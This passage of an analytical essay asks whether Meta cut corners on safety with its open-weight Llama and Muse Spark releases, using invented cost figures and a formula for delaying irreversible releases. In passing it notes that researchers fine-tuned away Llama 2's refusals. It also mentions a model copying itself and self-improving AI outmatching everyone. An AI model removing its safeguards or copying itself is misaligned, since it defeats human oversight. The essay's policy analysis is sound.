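| After the release | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
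| After the release, if sharing also halves enmity | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

The last row is included because Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and discoveries as one way to build trust between teams. In this example, enmity would have to fall to a third of its original level to make up for the leader's smaller margin. Sharing could therefore make the race safer, but only if it greatly reduced the enmity between teams. Meta's releases have come with sharp public criticism of OpenAI and Anthropic, so there is little sign of that so far.

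The example probably exaggerates Meta's effect on the leaders. Llama mostly helped organisations that were well behind, and a university being able to fine-tune a good model gives a leader little reason to hurry. The more likely effect was to let more developers take part, as when DeepSeek borrowed from LLaMA's design.

### Equal testing, unequal risk

Suppose a closed developer and an open developer have equally capable models, and each spends $10 million on testing before release. Each has a 10% chance of missing a serious way to misuse its model. If that happens, criminals cause $50 million of damage a month until someone stops them or the model goes out of use after two years.

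The closed developer could run a $6 million monitoring system that would catch the misuse after one month. It instead chooses a $2 million system that takes three months. The open developer cannot monitor downloaded copies, so it cannot save money by choosing a slower monitoring system.

| Invented figures | Closed developer | Open developer |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on testing | $10 million | $10 million |
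| Saved by choosing weaker monitoring | $4 million | $0 |
| Duration of misuse if the tests miss it | 3 months | 24 months |
| Expected damage | $15 million | $120 million |

The closed developer clearly cut corners, because it chose not to spend $4 million that would have lowered expected damage by $10 million. It looks worse if developers are judged by how much effort they saved. The open developer saved nothing on testing or monitoring, but its model causes eight times as much expected damage, so it looks far worse when judged by the remaining risk.

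An open developer that spends only as much on tests as a closed one therefore meets a lower standard of care. To bring its expected damage down to $15 million, it would need tests thorough enough to cut the chance of missing the problem from 10% to 1.25%. Alternatively, other people's defences would have to reduce the monthly damage from $50 million to about $6 million.

The open developer could also have kept its weights private, and whether publishing them counts as cutting corners depends on its reason. It is cutting corners if it publishes because a monitored service would cost too much to run. Publishing so that researchers can study the model may be a mistake, but the developer is then taking a risk for the sake of a benefit, not to save time or money.

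The example leaves out the benefits of openness and assumes that criminals don't already have an equally useful model. If they do, most of the damage would happen anyway, and the marginal risk of the release is much smaller than $120 million.

### Openness as a safety measure

Zuckerberg rejects the idea that keeping weights private makes AI safer. In his July 2024 letter, he divided the dangers of AI into unintentional and intentional harm. Unintentional harm is any that the people running a model did not want, such as bad medical advice or, more speculatively, a model that copies itself. He argued that open models should cause less unintentional harm because many people can examine them, as programmers examine open-source software.

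Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, disagrees with the comparison. He told Wired that people cannot scrutinise AI models as they can other software, according to Columbia Journalism Review. A programmer can read a faulty line of code and correct it, but a model's faults lie in billions of numbers that nobody can read like code. Outsiders can still find faults by testing the model, so the comparison partly holds despite Hinton's objection.

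Zuckerberg's argument works fairly well for unintentional harm, because the people running the model also want the harm to stop. If a researcher finds that a model gives dangerous medical advice, a hospital using it will probably want to install a corrected version. The argument is weaker for deliberate misuse, because a criminal would want to keep the old version.

Zuckerberg therefore makes a different argument about intentional harm in the letter. He thought that wide access would let "larger actors" check "smaller bad actors", since governments and large companies would have the same models and far more computing power to run them. He also argued that hostile states like China would steal closed models anyway, so secrecy would mainly keep the models from universities, start-ups and small businesses.

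The argument about theft is weaker than the one about computing power. If weights are easy to steal, closed developers should protect them better. Publication also gives the model to every government and criminal group, not just to the one government that would steal it.

#### The balance of power

In his August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg extended the idea of checks to superintelligence and called a balance of power "the foundation of safety". He argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose. If everyone had one, he said, trials would be fairer than they are today, when the richer side can often afford better lawyers. Likewise, he argued that if only one person had a superintelligent hacker, they could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, people would find and fix the flaws.

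The comparison with a court makes Zuckerberg's case look stronger than it is. In a trial, both sides get a hearing under the same rules and a judge decides between them, but in computer security the defender has to fix every serious flaw while the attacker needs only one. Defenders may still win, because they can search their own code first and with more computing power. Zuckerberg noted that companies dealing with recent security incidents, including Hugging Face, had used open models to repair flaws. But many hospitals and small firms are slow to install even free repairs.

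His theory is harder to defend for biology, and his own proposals reflect this. He asked governments to restrict the production and distribution of harmful materials and to approve new cures faster. He did not suggest that giving everyone a superintelligent biologist would protect people in the short term. His requests to governments are sensible, but they may take years to carry out, and released weights spread within hours.

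Some of his proposals would make open release safer. He wanted developers to give the government partly trained versions of new models and provide engineers to help secure critical systems. This head start is more valuable for an open release than a closed one, because nobody can arrange it once an open model has been released.

Meta can give billions of people access to AI through its free apps without publishing any weights. Open weights also make people independent of Meta, because it could not take the model away once they had come to rely on it. The main benefit of open weights for the balance of power is therefore that nobody can recall them, which is also what worries critics.

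Zuckerberg also raised a problem with his own theory. An AI that improved itself might get a hundred times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of power, so a developer with a fraction of the world's computing power could outmatch everyone else combined. His solution was for companies that share his aims to build enough data centres to keep up in self-improvement while using most of their capacity for people's own goals. Published weights contribute little to this, because they don't give the people who download them any computing power.

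His critics also object to the choice he offers. *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, a post on a personal blog, calls it a false choice between control by an elite and distribution by Meta. Governments could also require independent audits, regulate high-risk uses or make companies pay when their products cause harm. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on the dangers of advanced AI, went further in a press statement, describing Meta's path as one of "human replacement and disempowerment" and calling for governments to help pause advanced AI development, according to Fortune (2026). Aguirre's objection applies to closed developers as much as to Meta. The blog's is more useful for judging open release, since audits and liability can apply to both open and closed models.

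### Irreversibility and proliferation

The main argument against open release is that nobody can undo it, as the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 points out. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some models might soon be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They thought developers could get many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as by giving selected researchers access.

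A decision that cannot be undone is worth delaying if the delay is likely to reveal something. Let p be the chance that the model is seriously dangerous, d the chance that a delay would reveal the danger if it exists, H the harm from publishing a dangerous model, and B the benefit lost by waiting. Waiting is better when

p × d × H > B

Suppose the harm would be 100 units, and a six-month delay would lose 3 units of benefit. If six months of use through an API would certainly reveal any danger, waiting is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 3%. If it would reveal the danger only half the time, the chance of danger has to be above 6%. If it would never reveal the danger, API use gives no reason to wait.

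The argument therefore supports caution with new and powerful models more than it supports keeping weights private permanently. Once people have used a model widely for a year without serious trouble, the developer will probably learn little from another six months of use. However, use through an API reveals little about how retrained copies would behave.

Critics also worry about proliferation, the spread of dangerous abilities to people who could not have developed them. Hinton said of open models that "People fine-tune models for their own purposes", and that some of those purposes are very bad. One person with the skill to remove a model's safeguards can publish the altered copy, and thousands of people with no training in machine learning can then use it. Safeguards that most criminals could not remove therefore do much less good if one person removes them and shares the result.

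Supporters of openness can reply that a concentration of power may be just as hard to reverse. If one company or government gained a superintelligent AI that nobody could match, the rest of the world might never be able to correct the mistake. They can also argue that keeping one model private does little while other developers publish equivalent ones. Fortune (2026) describes Chinese open models as "getting uncomfortably close to the American frontier", so an American developer that holds back a weaker model may only send its users to a Chinese one.

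Critics have a good answer to the first point, which is that a developer can help prevent a monopoly without publishing its newest model immediately. An open model that is six months old still gives people an alternative to closed ones, and defenders have had six months to prepare for it. The second point is harder to answer when a comparable open model is already in wide use, but it does not help a developer whose model would be the first of its kind available to download.

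Some closed developers accept much of this. Anthropic says it does not support a ban on open-weight models but wants stronger safety tests for more capable ones, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026). Anthropic has a commercial interest in this advice, because it competes with open models and would gain if they took longer to appear. But tests that depend on a model's capability are a reasonable compromise, and Meta's own framework now requires them.

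### Five of Meta's decisions

| Decision | Available precaution | Did Meta skip it? | Was speed or cost the reason? | Cutting corners on safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | Testing a version retrained for harm; a trial period as a closed model | Trial period: yes. Retrained version: Meta reported no such test | Unknown | Possibly |
| Ranking an unreleased Maverick (April 2025) | Quoting the released version's rating | Yes | Unknown; the higher rating made the model look better | No, because the precaution concerned honesty about performance |
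| Wording of the safety framework (February 2025) | A fixed baseline and a numerical limit on added risk | Yes | Unknown; Meta cited immature science for the lack of numbers | Not shown |
| Closing Muse Spark (April 2026) | Keeping the weights private | No | Does not apply | No |
| Releasing Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Publishing the full evaluation before the weights | Yes | Unknown, but a short delay would have been enough | Probably, if haste was the reason |

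Meta tested Llama 3.1 for dangerous uses. Volunteers attempted hacking challenges or planned fictitious chemical and biological attacks, some with the model's help and some without, and the Llama Team reported that the model did not significantly improve their performance. But these studies do not show what the model could do after someone had retrained it, and researchers had already removed Llama 2's refusals by fine-tuning it in 2023. Meta could have tested retrained versions of Llama 3.1 before it published the weights.

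Zuckerberg seems to have sincerely thought that openness made Llama safer, which would be a reason other than saving time to release it immediately. But Meta was also racing to match GPT-4, and a trial period would have made Llama 3.1 less impressive by the time people could download it. The lack of any known catastrophe since then also doesn't settle whether Meta cut corners, because a precaution can be worth taking even when nothing goes wrong without it.

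The Maverick episode concerned how Meta presented the model's quality, not its safety. If Meta had quoted the released version's rating, customers would have had a more accurate idea of the model's quality, but the model would have been no less dangerous. It would have been a safety matter if Meta had also run its safety tests on a specially prepared version, but there is no evidence that it did.

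Meta's February 2025 framework was worded loosely enough that Meta could have accepted a dangerous model because a rival already had an equally dangerous one. That wording would do harm only if it changed a decision, and no known release depended on it. But Meta published too little about Llama 4 to show whether it had applied the framework at all. Meta has since adopted a stricter test, so better wording was possible, though it may have been harder to adopt in 2025.

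Keeping Muse Spark's weights private was a precaution, because Meta relied partly on safeguards on its own servers to reduce the model's chemical and biological risk. eWeek reports that the company cited safety concerns when it declined to release the weights. Meta also had a commercial reason, since it was preparing to sell access, but that does not make the precaution less effective. Under this definition, a developer's motive matters only when the developer skips a precaution.

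Muse Spark Open is the most difficult case for Meta. In April 2026 Meta promised to publish its evaluation results and the reasons for its deployment decisions, but in October it released the weights before the full report. OpenAI had already shown that better timing was practical when it published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* on 5 August 2025, the day it released gpt-oss. Anyone could read about the strengthened versions as soon as they could download the model.

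Suppose again that a dangerous release would cause 100 units of harm, and that publishing the report two weeks before the weights would reduce the benefit by 0.2 units. Under the formula for waiting, the delay would be worthwhile if there were more than a 0.2% chance that outside readers would find a serious danger in the report and persuade Meta to hold the weights back.

Chinese competition gave Meta some reason to hurry, and it had told developers in August to expect the weights within weeks. Nobody outside the company knows whether either consideration decided the release date. It is also unclear how much work remained. Meta may have finished every test and had only the results left to write up, in which case it skipped a chance for outsiders to check its work. But if it had not finished testing a version retrained to cause harm, it skipped the most important safety precaution for an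 open release.
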